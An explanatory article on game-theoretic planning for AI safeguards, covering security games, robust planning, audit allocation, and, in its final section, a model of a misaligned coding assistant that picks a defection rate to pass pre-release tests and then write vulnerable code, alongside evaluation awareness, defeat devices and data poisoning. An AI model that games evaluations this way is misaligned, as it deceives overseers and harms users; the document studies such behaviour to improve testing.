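# Game-theoretic planning when attackers, AI systems and developers respond to safety measures

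## Planning against nature and planning against someone who reacts

Game-theoretic planning means choosing a course of action using a model in which other parties also make choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) defines game theory as the study of how the interactions of rational players, each with their own preferences, produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. A simpler kind of planning leaves out the other parties. A farmer choosing a sowing date must consider the weather, but the date does not affect the weather. In models of this kind, the weather is called "nature".

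AI safety planners use both kinds of model to choose safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harm from an AI system, such as refusal training, filters, audits or limits on access. They can treat the world as nature only if no one behaves differently once a safeguard is in place.

A single hypothetical example illustrates all the terms. A developer runs a chatbot that people can reach through an app or through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. The developer's one team of reviewers can read the day's traffic on one route but not both. Some malicious users, people who try to use an AI system to do harm, want the chatbot to write malware.

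### The vocabulary of games

A player is someone who chooses among actions and cares about the outcome. Here the developer chooses a route to review and a malicious user chooses a route to try. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one player. The developer gets +1 if the malicious user tries the reviewed route and −1 if they try the other. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. This game is zero-sum if the malicious user gets −1 when the developer gets +1, and +1 when the developer gets −1.

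A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the malicious user always comes through the API, the developer's best response is to review the API. But if the developer always reviews the API, the malicious user's best response is to use the app. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing their choice alone. This game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, because the malicious user gains by switching routes whenever the developer is reviewing the one they use, and otherwise the developer gains by switching. Game theorists call this game matching pennies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and machine learning, presents it as the smallest game with no such equilibrium.

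The solution is a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among actions at random with set probabilities, such as tossing a coin each morning to decide where the reviewers go. If both players toss fair coins, each has an expected payoff of 0 and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players may randomise.

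An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Suppose two rival developers each choose between testing for another month and releasing now, with the payoffs Garrido-Merchán uses for the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both test and 1 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does (5 instead of 3 if the rival tests, 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases). So both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. The game is not zero-sum, because the payoffs add up to 6 if both test and 2 if both release.

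In the games so far, the players move without seeing each other's choice. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds to that commitment. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose such games as a framework for AI safety. Security agencies have already used them to schedule patrols, including at Los Angeles International Airport. In the proposed framework, a defender spreads limited resources over several targets, and the attacker observes the defender's strategy before picking one target. If the strategy is random, the attacker knows the probabilities but not which choice the defender will make on a given day. If the developer commits to reviewing the API on 70 per cent of days, a malicious user will go through the app and meet a reviewer three times in ten, which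 gives the developer an expected payoff of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Committing to an even split gives 0, the best a leader can do in this game.

In the textbook model, the follower plays a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) also considers a fallible follower whose accuracy depends on a number λ. At λ = 0 the follower picks at random, and as λ grows without limit its behaviour approaches a best response. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), an example from AI, the leader is a laboratory that commits to a release policy. The policy fixes the capabilities of a defender and an adversary, who then play a zero-sum game. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus the loss from delaying the release.

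### Nature as a player

When no opponent controls part of a situation, game theorists still model that part as a player, called nature, which determines events by chance or by a fixed rule. In a model of poker, nature deals the cards. In a model of the chatbot, nature might determine how often an innocent question draws a dangerous answer. Because nature has no aims, the notion of a best response does not properly apply to it.

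Models in which nature is the only other party also use the word "equilibrium", though not always in the same sense. It helps to distinguish three ways of treating a planner's surroundings: as a lottery, as an imagined worst case, and as a real party that responds.

A developer is choosing between two filters against accidental harmful answers. Filter A catches 75 per cent of them and filter B catches 70 per cent. If catching all of them is worth 10, A is worth 7.5 and B is worth 7, so the developer chooses A. In general, the planner picks the plan *x* with the highest average payoff, which is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*, *s*) over all events *s*. Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of event *s*, and *u*(*x*, *s*) is the payoff of plan *x* if *s* happens. The probabilities are known and are the same for every plan.

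Garrido-Merchán proves that in a one-player game, a strategy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it uses only actions with the highest payoff. With no other players to respond to, a best response is just a choice that maximizes the player's own payoff. The result also holds for planning over many steps. Calling such a plan an equilibrium therefore means only that it is the planner's own best choice.

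Another result in the monograph is that if every player but one follows a fixed rule, the remaining player faces an ordinary planning problem, whose solution is a best response to those rules. A developer can therefore treat malicious users as part of nature, without error, as long as their habits don't change. Suppose 80 per cent of logged malicious attempts come through the API. Reviewing the API every day is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and this figure is correct until the 80 per cent changes. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the condition fails whenever the other players are learning at the same time. How much the developer then loses depends on which targets attackers can switch to.

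**An imagined opponent within a stated set.** The planner often does not know the odds. Suppose filter A's catch rate is somewhere between 60 and 90 per cent, while B's is certain to be 70 per cent. The midpoint of A's range, 75 per cent, still favours A, but a cautious planner compares the worst cases, 60 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B, and chooses B. This is the maximin plan, the one whose worst possible result is the least bad. Garrido-Merchán, whose numbers these are, remarks that no amount of data on A's average outcome would settle the disagreement, because one criterion compares averages and the other compares worst cases.

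Engineers call this robust planning. The planner first writes down an uncertainty set, which contains all the probabilities thought possible, and then looks for the plan *x* that maximises the lowest average payoff across all *p* in the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), describes this as a game between the planner and an adversarial nature, which picks the worst member of the set. As Garrido-Merchán sets out, under technical conditions on the set, a robust planning problem is exactly a two-player zero-sum game, and the best robust plan is the planner's equilibrium strategy.

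When planning against nature, which has no stake in the outcome, the equilibrium is a device for calculation. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) argue that ordinary robust plans are too cautious because they guard against everything going wrong at once. They instead allow nature only a limited number of departures from the expected values. One of their examples is a helicopter route on which there may be a storm. To prove that their method finds the best plan, they construct a game in which planner and nature take turns, write down a strategy for each, and show that each is a best response to the other. They then use the planner's strategy as the plan.

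*Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) takes much the same approach to a medical treatment problem. A planner has beliefs about how a patient's disease behaves, and an imaginary adversary shifts those beliefs, within limits, in the least favourable direction. The computer finds the equilibrium by having each side respond repeatedly to the average of the other's past play. The result is a treatment plan, and the adversary's strategy does not describe the behaviour of any real actor.

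The modeller also decides what the imagined opponent can see. Suilen and colleagues point out that the best plan and its value can change depending on whether nature is assumed to observe the planner's latest action, and *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this assumption as a way to limit the adversary's power. In the two-route example, the malicious user could be replaced by a software fault on one route, without the developer knowing which. If nature has to place the fault before the morning's coin toss, the toss guarantees an average of 0. If nature may place it afterwards, no plan guarantees more than −1. A real fault does not react to where the reviewers go, so the modeller chooses between the two versions according to how much caution seems wise.

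**A real party that responds.** In the remaining case, somebody outside the model's control learns of the plan and acts on it. The planner's payoff is *u*(*x*, *r*(*x*)), where *r*(*x*) is the other party's response to plan *x*. If that party is a player, *r*(*x*) depends on its own payoffs, which need not be the negative of the planner's.

A reactive environment changes its behaviour depending on the plan chosen, while a non-reactive one does not. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) simulated the difference with four slot machines, each with two arms, one of which pays in any given round. The indifferent machine paid out regardless of the player's strategy, the friendly one shifted the reward towards the arm the player favoured, and two hostile ones shifted it away, one more strongly than the other. The player either tossed a coin in each of 1,000 rounds or followed a fixed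 rule that pulled each arm exactly 500 times, so both strategies used the arms about equally often. The paper's formula gives the coin-tosser an average reward of 0.5 a round on all four machines. The fixed rule also averages 0.5 on the indifferent machine, but about 0.72 on the friendly one and 0.28 and 0.13 on the hostile ones.

The demonstration assumes that the machines have access to the player's strategy, which a real opponent would have to discover. But it leads to a usable test. In a non-reactive environment, once the planner's action is known, knowing the plan behind it doesn't help predict what the environment will do. If knowing the plan does help, the environment has somehow obtained information about it. The developer could run two review schedules with the same number of hours on each route, one random and one fixed by weekday, and see whether malicious attempts cluster on the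 unreviewed days of the fixed one. Ortega and Legg caution that learning an environment's attitude from past rounds requires further assumptions, such as that the attitude stays the same.

The definition has two other merits. It covers helpful reactions, such as users starting to report faults when they see that a developer fixes them. It also concerns only behaviour, so one can ask whether an AI system reacts to a safeguard without first deciding whether the system cares about anything.

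### What stays fixed when the plan changes

The lottery's odds stay the same whichever plan the planner chooses, and robust planning assumes the same of the set of possibilities. The worst case within the set can differ between plans, but choosing a plan does not add possibilities to the set. Suppose the range of 60 to 90 per cent for filter A came from tests on last year's requests, and users who run into the filter reword their requests until it catches only 20 per cent. The set did not include that figure, so the guarantee of 6 no longer holds. The developer could widen the set in advance, but this would not settle whether worst-case planning can replace a model of reactions. The question is then whether the odds, or at least the set of possibilities, stay the same when a developer deploys an AI system and changes its safeguards.

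The same equations serve for a real opponent and an imagined one, so they cannot settle which one a planner faces. Kim and colleagues let the attacker in their games stand for malicious people, for uncertainty about where failures occur, or "even nature". The meaning of the result depends on which is intended. With a real attacker, it includes a prediction of where that person will strike, which could be wrong, while with nature it only measures how bad things could get.

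Malicious users, AI systems and developers might all respond to safety measures. Malicious users are the obvious case, since a person whose request for malware is refused can split it into harmless-looking parts. Kim and colleagues describe a similar problem with poisoned training data, which an attacker plants so that a model will learn to misbehave. They argue that filters that treat such data as a fixed sorting task encourage attackers to craft samples that stay below the detection threshold, and that around 250 samples can be enough to poison a model.

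The deployed AI system may also react to safety measures. If the chatbot gives safer answers when the input looks like a test, a stricter test before release may change its behaviour in the test but not with customers. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a system's recognition that it is probably being tested. Kim and colleagues cite work on models that behave differently under evaluation, but they prefer not to attribute agency to the AI model and treat only people and institutions as strategic players. Choosing a game-theoretic model therefore already involves the disagreement over whether an AI system counts as a player.

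Rival developers can also react to safety measures. If a company holds its chatbot back for a month of testing, a competitor may respond by testing less and releasing sooner. The delay would then change the risk from both companies' products.

Evidence on these reactions comes from formal models, controlled experiments and field records. Researchers can use a formal model to calculate how well a plan works if the other side reacts in an assumed way, but the model cannot show that anyone does react that way. In an experiment, they can change the safeguard and hold everything else steady, though usually with simulated attackers and staged tasks. Field records, such as incident reports and companies' accounts of misuse, cover real attackers and real deployments. However, other things usually change when a safeguard is introduced, so it is hard to tell a reaction to it from a change that would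 have happened anyway.

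## Theory: dividing safeguards among targets when attackers choose where to strike

A developer has limited reviewers, filters and audits, and must decide how to divide them. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) models a defender who shares a limited resource among several sites, where damage at a site falls linearly with the amount spent there. If chance decides where damage occurs, the defender should concentrate on the sites where a unit does the most good. The best plan against an adversary is to spread the resource to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither plan matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

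### Ten units of effort and two routes

In another version of the chatbot example, with new invented numbers, the developer has ten units of effort to divide between the API and the app. A successful attempt at misuse does 100 units of harm through the API, where software can repeat a request thousands of times, and 60 through the app. Every attempt succeeds on an unprotected route, and each unit of effort spent on a route lowers the chance of success there by 8 percentage points. In last year's logs, 30 per cent of attempts came through the API and 70 per cent through the app.

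A planner who expects last year's odds to hold compares how much harm one more unit would prevent on each target. On the API it would prevent 0.3 × 100 × 0.08 = 2.4 per attempt, and on the app 0.7 × 60 × 0.08 = 3.36. Each additional unit prevents as much harm as the first, so the planner puts all ten on the app. The expected harm per attempt is then 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 × 0.2 = 38.4, the lowest possible at those odds.

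But this plan leaves the API unprotected. If attackers notice, they all go there, and every attempt does 100 units of harm. Researchers call it displacement when attacks shift to another target, method or tool after a defender has protected one.

When attackers choose their route, the developer has to plan for the route with the higher expected harm. With *x* units of effort on the API and the other 10 − *x* on the app, an attempt through the API does an expected 100 − 8*x* units of harm, and an attempt through the app does 60 − 4.8(10 − *x*), or 12 + 4.8*x*. Attackers prefer the route with the higher figure, so the developer gains by moving effort towards it until the two are equal, at *x* = 6.875. The maximin plan therefore puts 6.875 units on the API and 3.125 on the app, and an attempt on either route does an expected 45 units of harm. If last year's odds hold after all, that is 6.6 units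 more per attempt than under the all-app plan.

| Units on the API / on the app | Harm per attempt if last year's odds hold | Harm per attempt if every attacker picks the worse route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | 38.4 | 100 |
| 6.25 / 3.75 (in proportion to harm) | 44.4 | 50 |
| 6.875 / 3.125 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 / 0 | 48 | 60 |

The proportional plan comes close to the maximin plan here only because this version doesn't use the logs. If the developer instead divided effort in proportion to last year's expected harm (30 through the API, 42 through the app), the API would get about 4.2 units of effort, and attackers who react would do about 67 units of harm per attempt.

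Some real attackers will keep to the route they have always used, and others will probe for the weak one. Starting from the all-app plan, moving one unit to the API raises the expected loss by 3.36 − 2.4 = 0.96 on an attempt made from habit, and lowers it by 8 on an attempt by someone who reacts. If *f* is the share of attempts by attackers who react, the move is worthwhile when 8*f* is greater than 0.96(1 − *f*), that is, when *f* is above about 11 per cent. The same trade-off applies to every further unit until the routes are equal, so there is never a reason to stop partway. The developer therefore only needs to judge whether the share is above or below 11 per cent.

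The planner who trusts the logs also faces a threshold. If the API's share of attempts had been 38 per cent instead of 30, a unit would have done more good on the API than on the app, and the planner would have spent the whole budget there. An error of eight percentage points in the logs would move every reviewer from one route to the other.

Some of these results depend on the straight-line assumption. If instead each unit removes 15 per cent of the remaining chance of success, the planner who trusts last year's odds puts about 4 units on the API and 6 on the app, because the first few units on a route do the most good. Expected harm is then 31.5 if the odds hold and 52.5 if everyone moves to the API. Equalising harm across the routes takes about 6.6 units on the API and 3.4 on the app, and expected harm is 34.4 in both cases. The advice to put everything in one place when the odds are fixed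 therefore depends on constant returns, but the advice to equalise against an adversary holds under both assumptions. Ignoring attackers' reactions is still a mistake, though a smaller one than under the straight-line assumption.

### Commitment and what attackers can see

The developer in this example could publish the maximin plan at no loss, because attackers who know the division still cannot do more than 45. Whether the plan is secret or public matters more when the developer wants it to change what others do. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the value of commitment with a small abstract game whose payoffs happen to fit an inspection. A developer either inspects a business customer or doesn't, and the customer either complies with the rules or cheats. The developer gets 1 if it doesn't inspect and the customer cheats. Compliance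 adds 2 to the developer's payoff, and inspecting subtracts 1. The customer gets 1 for cheating without an inspection or for complying under one, and 0 otherwise.

If both choose at the same time, inspecting lowers the developer's payoff by 1 whatever the customer does, so the developer never inspects. The customer can work this out and cheats, which leaves the developer with 1. If the developer instead commits to inspecting half the time and the customer knows it, the customer does equally well by cheating or complying. If the customer then breaks the tie in the developer's favour by complying, the developer averages 2.5. Inspecting 51 per cent of the time makes complying strictly better for the customer and lowers the developer's average by only 0.01. The whole gain comes from the customer's knowledge of the policy. If the developer inspected half the time in secret, and the customer assumed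 there were no inspections and cheated, the developer would average 0.5, which is less than it gets by never inspecting.

A defender often doesn't know how much attackers can see, so choosing between a leader-follower plan and a Nash plan seems risky. Korzhyk and colleagues asked when the two plans are the same, as they always are in zero-sum games. They studied a broader class called security games, in which an attacker picks one target and the defender has limited resources for covering targets. Covering a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker, but the two sides may value the targets differently.

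They prove that in these games the defender's Nash plans are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. The defender's Nash plan therefore depends only on what the targets are worth to the attacker. The two-route example assumed that attackers value a route by the harm they can do there. If they instead want any success, on either route, the Nash plan puts five units on each. The attackers would then be indifferent between the routes, and slightly more effort on the API would send them to the app, where an attempt does 36 units of harm. If the developer has misjudged them and they do want harm, they go to the API and do 60. The 6.875 to 3.125 split holds harm to 45 whatever the attackers want. Compared with that split, planning for attackers who want any success reduces harm by 9 if the guess about their motives is right and increases it by 15 if the guess is wrong.

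A schedule is a set of targets that one unit of protection covers together. The main theorem is that if a unit that can cover a schedule can also cover any part of it, every leader-follower plan for the defender is also a Nash plan. The defender can therefore commit to such a plan without knowing whether attackers are watching. The condition holds for a police dog team that covers one airport terminal at a time, but fails for an air marshal who has to cover both an outbound and a return flight.

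When the condition fails, the two plans can differ greatly. In one of the paper's examples, a single unit covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker cares mostly about targets 1 and 2. The defender much prefers an attack on target 1, where its payoff is 9 if the target is uncovered and 10 if covered, to one on target 2, where its payoff is −3 or −2. If the attacker can see the plan, the defender covers the first pair only half the time, because more protection would push the attacker from target 1 to target 2. Its expected payoff is 9.5. If the attacker can't see the plan, covering targets 3 and 4 achieves nothing, so the defender always covers the first pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

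The theorem also fails when one attacker can hit several targets. This is probably the usual case online, where a malicious user can open several accounts and try every route in an afternoon. If losing a target would be disastrous but protection barely helps once an attack is under way, visible protection may still be worthwhile because attackers who see it go elsewhere, while hidden protection is nearly useless. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues with three targets, one unit of protection and an attacker who hits two targets, the leader-follower plan puts two thirds of the protection on the disastrous target and the Nash plan puts none there.

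In that example, the leader-follower plan gives the defender −5 if attackers see it and about −12.8 if they don't see it and attack as they would in the Nash equilibrium. The Nash plan gives −12.5 either way. Compared with choosing the better plan, a defender loses about 0.3 by wrongly assuming that attackers are watching and 7.5 by wrongly assuming that they aren't. Committing to the leader-follower plan therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that attackers are watching is above about 4 per cent. These numbers come from one constructed game, and other games may not favour commitment so strongly.

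Simulations compared the plans in 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With an attacker who hits one target, the leader-follower plan was a Nash plan in more than 94 per cent of games even where the condition on schedules failed, and the exceptions disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. With two or three simultaneous attacks, the plans differed in many games across a wide range of settings. The paper also sketches a model in which the attacker observes the defender's plan with a known probability. A plan that is both a leader-follower plan and a Nash plan remains an equilibrium plan whatever that probability is. If the two plans differ, the best plan at intermediate probabilities may be neither of them.

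Like the earlier coin toss, a randomised plan also stops working once attackers can see the day's draw as well as the odds. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a related debate among economists. It began with the argument that a leader may gain little from committing to a fixed choice if followers observe it imperfectly. Later papers found that a leader who commits to a randomised plan keeps the advantage.

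### The dispute over risk assessment for terrorism

Before anyone applied these models to AI, terrorism analysts were debating whether they needed to model attackers separately. Probabilistic risk assessment developed through the study of nuclear reactor accidents. Its practitioners multiply the estimated probability of each failure by the estimated damage, then rank risks by the result. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a version for terrorism that defines risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences.

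Ezell and four colleagues defended the approach in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010, arguing that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They said that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack or a pump failure, depends on what the analyst currently knows. Experts could, for instance, judge the relative likelihood of attacks from their technical difficulty.

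Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker, unlike a pump, can read a risk assessment and respond to it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking might choose the third, expecting the top two to be defended and the bottom two to be unlikely to work. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker knew it. Another attacker, unsure which attack would work, might choose whichever one the experts judge most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be right only because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The same expert estimates could therefore accompany entirely different risks, depending on how the attacker uses them.

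A subtler objection is that an attack's probability of success "given that it occurs" depends partly on the attacker's patience, which the formula omits. Attackers who wait until their chances are excellent succeed more often when they do attack than those who strike at the first opportunity.

Brown and Cox also argue that the method can fail when the assessment stays secret. Suppose an attacker can carry out either plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, with 60 per cent. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded undefended. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000, or of each plan to 200,000. Since B looks better to the attacker, a conventional analysis puts all the defence on B. But suppose the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would and the attacker uses it, and a 40 per cent chance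 that it would not and the attacker falls back on A. Defending against B alone saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Defending against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

This example proves less than it seems to, because the attacker responds to his own research and never to the defence. The odds of 60 and 40 per cent are the same whichever plan the defender picks, so the environment is non-reactive by the definition in the previous section. A risk analyst who used those odds, and who knew that B always succeeds when the attacker chooses it, would get the right answer from the ordinary formula. The mistake is to predict the attacker's choice from the defender's information when the attacker will have better information. By contrast, the analysis itself changes the attacker's behaviour in Brown and Cox's two examples about rankings.

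Their remaining example is relevant to anyone who plans from logs. There are two kinds of attacker, but the defender's records don't distinguish them. The records show that 46 per cent of 1,100 type A attacks succeeded and 11 per cent of 1,011 type B attacks did, which makes A look like the weak point.

| Success rate | Type A attacks | Type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
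| Ordinary attackers | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| Both together | 46% (505 of 1,100) | 11% (110 of 1,011) |

For each kind of attacker, an attack on B is about twice as likely to succeed as one on A. A looks dangerous only because the elite attackers happened to favour it. If the defender strengthens A and attackers move to B, each kind will succeed about twice as often as before. A developer could misread its misuse logs in the same way. A high success rate on the API may show only that skilled people use it, and doesn't show how well they would do through the app.

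Ezell and his colleagues are right that probability theory allows analysts to assign odds to a person's choice, and Brown and Cox accept this. Brown and Cox write that expert probabilities are not themselves the problem, and that decision trees or game trees could represent what the attacker may learn. The main question is whether one set of odds can be used for every plan. In the two-route example, the odds are 30 and 70 per cent under last year's defences and might be 100 and 0 per cent once all ten units go to the app. An analyst who estimated separate odds for each plan could still use the older method of multiplying and adding. But estimating those odds requires some account of how attackers decide, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

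Brown and Cox recommend robust planning over all the odds consistent with what the attacker might know. In the example of plans A and B, they list three possibilities: the attacker can research B, can research both, or can learn nothing useful about either. Defending B alone could lead to as many as 342,000 expected deaths, if the attacker can research both and uses A when both would work. Light defence of both never leads to more than 144,000. The recommendation is sound for that list, but like any uncertainty set, the list leaves out whatever the defender hasn't thought of, such as a plan C. That is awkward for Brown and Cox, whose main point is that attackers know things the defender doesn't.

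Their examples are also deliberately simple and hypothetical. They show that conventional assessments can go badly wrong, but not how often. That is difficult to learn from practice. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, there is little developed work on how the US government actually assesses terrorism risk, even though these assessments are increasingly important to strategy.

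### Security games for AI audits

Kim and colleagues take the other side of that dispute for AI in their 2026 proposal, which applies security games to training data, evaluation and deployment.

For training data, the attackers are people who supply corrupted examples. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on human judgements about which of two answers is better, often bought from crowdsourcing platforms, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of these judgements can shift a model's behaviour. The defender is the team that checks the data, which commits to a randomised policy for dividing its checks among samples and annotators. The harm from a corrupted sample is the distance it moves the model from a written standard, such as a published list of rules for the model's conduct. Kim and colleagues point out in their preprint that the attacker has to corrupt the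 data before the audit, but the defender still counts as the leader because it fixes its policy before the attack.

Attackers will rarely know the whole audit policy, but they may learn parts of it, such as which annotators tend to have their work checked again. Kim and colleagues propose the conservative assumption that the attacker sees everything, since a policy that holds up when some of it leaks will probably hold up when less does. For an attacker with one target, the theorem about schedules supports this assumption, because checks on individual samples can be divided freely. But someone who plants 250 poisoned documents is hitting 250 targets, and Korzhyk and colleagues found that leader-follower and Nash plans often differ when an attacker has multiple targets. The three-target example suggests that planning for an attacker who sees the policy may still lose the defender little if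 the attacker doesn't see it, but nobody has shown this for data audits.

For evaluation, the defender is an auditing organisation that divides reviewers, who may be human experts or weaker AI models, among fields such as coding, medicine and law. Coding errors may be frequent and fairly harmless, while medical errors may be rarer and much worse. Solving the game determines how many reviewers each field gets. The reviewers then attack the model in their field with the usual methods, such as prompts designed to get past its refusals.

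Golany and colleagues' result shows the risk of using an adversary to represent mere uncertainty about where failures will occur. Suppose the API and the app in the two-route example were two fields of work, and failures arose by accident in the proportions 30 to 70. A developer that split its effort 6.875 to 3.125 to guard against a nonexistent attacker would suffer 45 units of harm per failure instead of 38.4, an increase of 17 per cent. If the developer doesn't know the proportions, a guarantee of the same harm in either field may be worth that increase, but it then needs a different argument, based on the developer's ignorance.

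In deployment, the defender decides which model or team of models handles each task, since capable models are expensive and cheaper ones fail more often. The targets are the tasks, such as writing code or processing sensitive data. An "attack" is either a hostile prompt aimed at a task that a weaker model handles or an ordinary failure on such a task.

A standard security game may also misrepresent the resources that inspection takes in some of this work. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which models one auditor facing many different agents, distinguishes audits from security games on this point. In a security game, the resources needed for inspection don't grow with the number of attackers, just as a road checkpoint needs the same staff whether one car passes or a thousand. A reviewer who reads transcripts or checks annotators' work has to spend time on each one, so a thousand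 suspects need far more reviewing than ten. In the paper's model, the auditor sets a probability of checking each possible report, which changes what each choice is worth to the agents and so steers them towards some choices and away from others. This seems closer to the position of a developer with thousands of annotators or millions of users.

Kim and colleagues published their proposal in a conference track for new ideas, and it contains no experiment and no worked allocation. They list several obstacles. To fill in the payoffs, a developer would need to know how much each data point changes a model's behaviour, while annotators collude and the data drift. Human experts, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of error, and no common framework exists for counting them as units of one resource. Many tasks have several steps and don't divide neatly into targets. In deployment,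 the developer would have to learn how risky each model is on each task while already relying on the plan. They leave empirical testbeds to future work. The successes they cite come from patrol schedules, where planners could list the terminals or flights. Solving the two-route example required only two harms and the effect of one unit of effort. A developer dividing reviewers among the uses of a general-purpose model would have to estimate such figures for an open-ended set of tasks, and revise them as the model and its users change.

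## Theory: testing an AI system that may behave differently when tested

Kim and colleagues leave out of their security games the possibility that an AI system responds to the tests a developer runs before release.

A developer who tests a system gives it many tasks, counts the failures and expects a similar failure rate on customers' tasks. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, points out that this inference assumes stationarity, meaning that the system behaves in nearly the same way in both settings and does not react to being tested. The usual response to missed failures is more varied and more hostile testing. Santos-Grueiro argues that this keeps the assumption, because it treats testing as a search for errors in a large but fixed set of inputs. A system that complies only where it recognises an evaluation would pass the additional tests too.

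The standard comparison is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, cited in both *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026). Some of the company's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode, so accurate test measurements were poor evidence of emissions on the road. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, defines the AI equivalent by three elements: something that detects an evaluation, a concealed change of behaviour in response, and a resulting gap between performance in evaluation and in deployment. He claims that such devices can arise in current systems without anyone building them in.

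### A thousand clean tests

Kovařík and colleagues work through an example of a company that has built a coding assistant and worries that it may write code with security holes. On each task, the assistant either complies by writing secure code or defects by writing vulnerable code. An aligned assistant always complies, while a misaligned one prefers to defect after deployment. The company initially considers the two equally likely. It runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if it sees no defection, after which customers will use it 10,000 times.

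The company wants a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. The simplest safety case assumes that a misaligned assistant defects on a fixed 1 per cent of tasks, independently each time. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is then 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, while an aligned assistant always passes. If the assistant was equally likely to be aligned or misaligned before testing, passing every test reduces the probability that it is misaligned to below 1 in 20,000. A misaligned assistant would write vulnerable code about 100 times in 10,000 uses.

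Much of this confidence depends on the assumed rate of 1 per cent. A misaligned assistant with a fixed rate of 0.1 per cent would have a 37 per cent chance of passing, and a clean record would lower the probability of misalignment only from 50 to 27 per cent. The safety case would therefore be weak even for a system that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, unless the company has reason to rule out low rates. The company could run more tests, though, and 10,000 would almost certainly reveal a fixed rate of 0.1 per cent.

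### A system that chooses how often to defect

Now suppose that a misaligned assistant chooses the rate of defection, *p*, that best serves its aims, and cannot tell tests from real use. Game theorists call this inability imperfect recall. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains that in a game of perfect recall no player ever forgets anything. An assistant with perfect recall could remember having finished its tests. One with imperfect recall meets each task as if it were the first, and must use the same *p* throughout.

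Imperfect recall would be an odd assumption about a person, but a developer can impose it on software. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), the fullest analysis of this kind of game, suggests running many copies of the system in parallel or resetting it to the same initial state before each task. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) also lists testing before deployment among the possible uses of AI agents designed to forget.

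In the simplest version, a defection in real use is worth 1 to the misaligned assistant, while compliant use and never being deployed are both worth 0. Its expected payoff is the chance of passing all the tests times the expected number of defections afterwards, (1 − *p*)^1,000 × 10,000*p*. Always complying gives a payoff of 0, and so does always defecting, because the company then never deploys the assistant. Only a random mixture gives a positive expected payoff. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that a lone decision-maker with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomise, whereas one with imperfect recall may have to. In the two-route example, the coin toss stopped an opponent from predicting the choice, but here randomising lets one fixed rule produce compliance in the tests and some defections later.

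With *N* tests, the payoff is proportional to (1 − *p*)^*N* × *p*. Setting its derivative to zero gives 1 − *p* = *Np*, so the best defection rate is *p* = 1/(*N* + 1), or 1 in 1,001 for 1,000 tests. At that rate the assistant has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes it defects about 10 times on average in 10,000 uses. A clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent, because an aligned assistant would be certain to pass.

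These figures are the same as for a fixed rate of 0.1 per cent, so a company with 1,000 clean tests could not tell the two cases apart. They give different figures when the company changes the number of tests.

| Tests | Chance of passing, fixed rate 1% | Chance of passing, fixed rate 0.1% | Chance of passing, chosen rate | Defections in 10,000 uses, chosen rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 37% | 99 |
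| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 37% | 10 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 37% | 1 |

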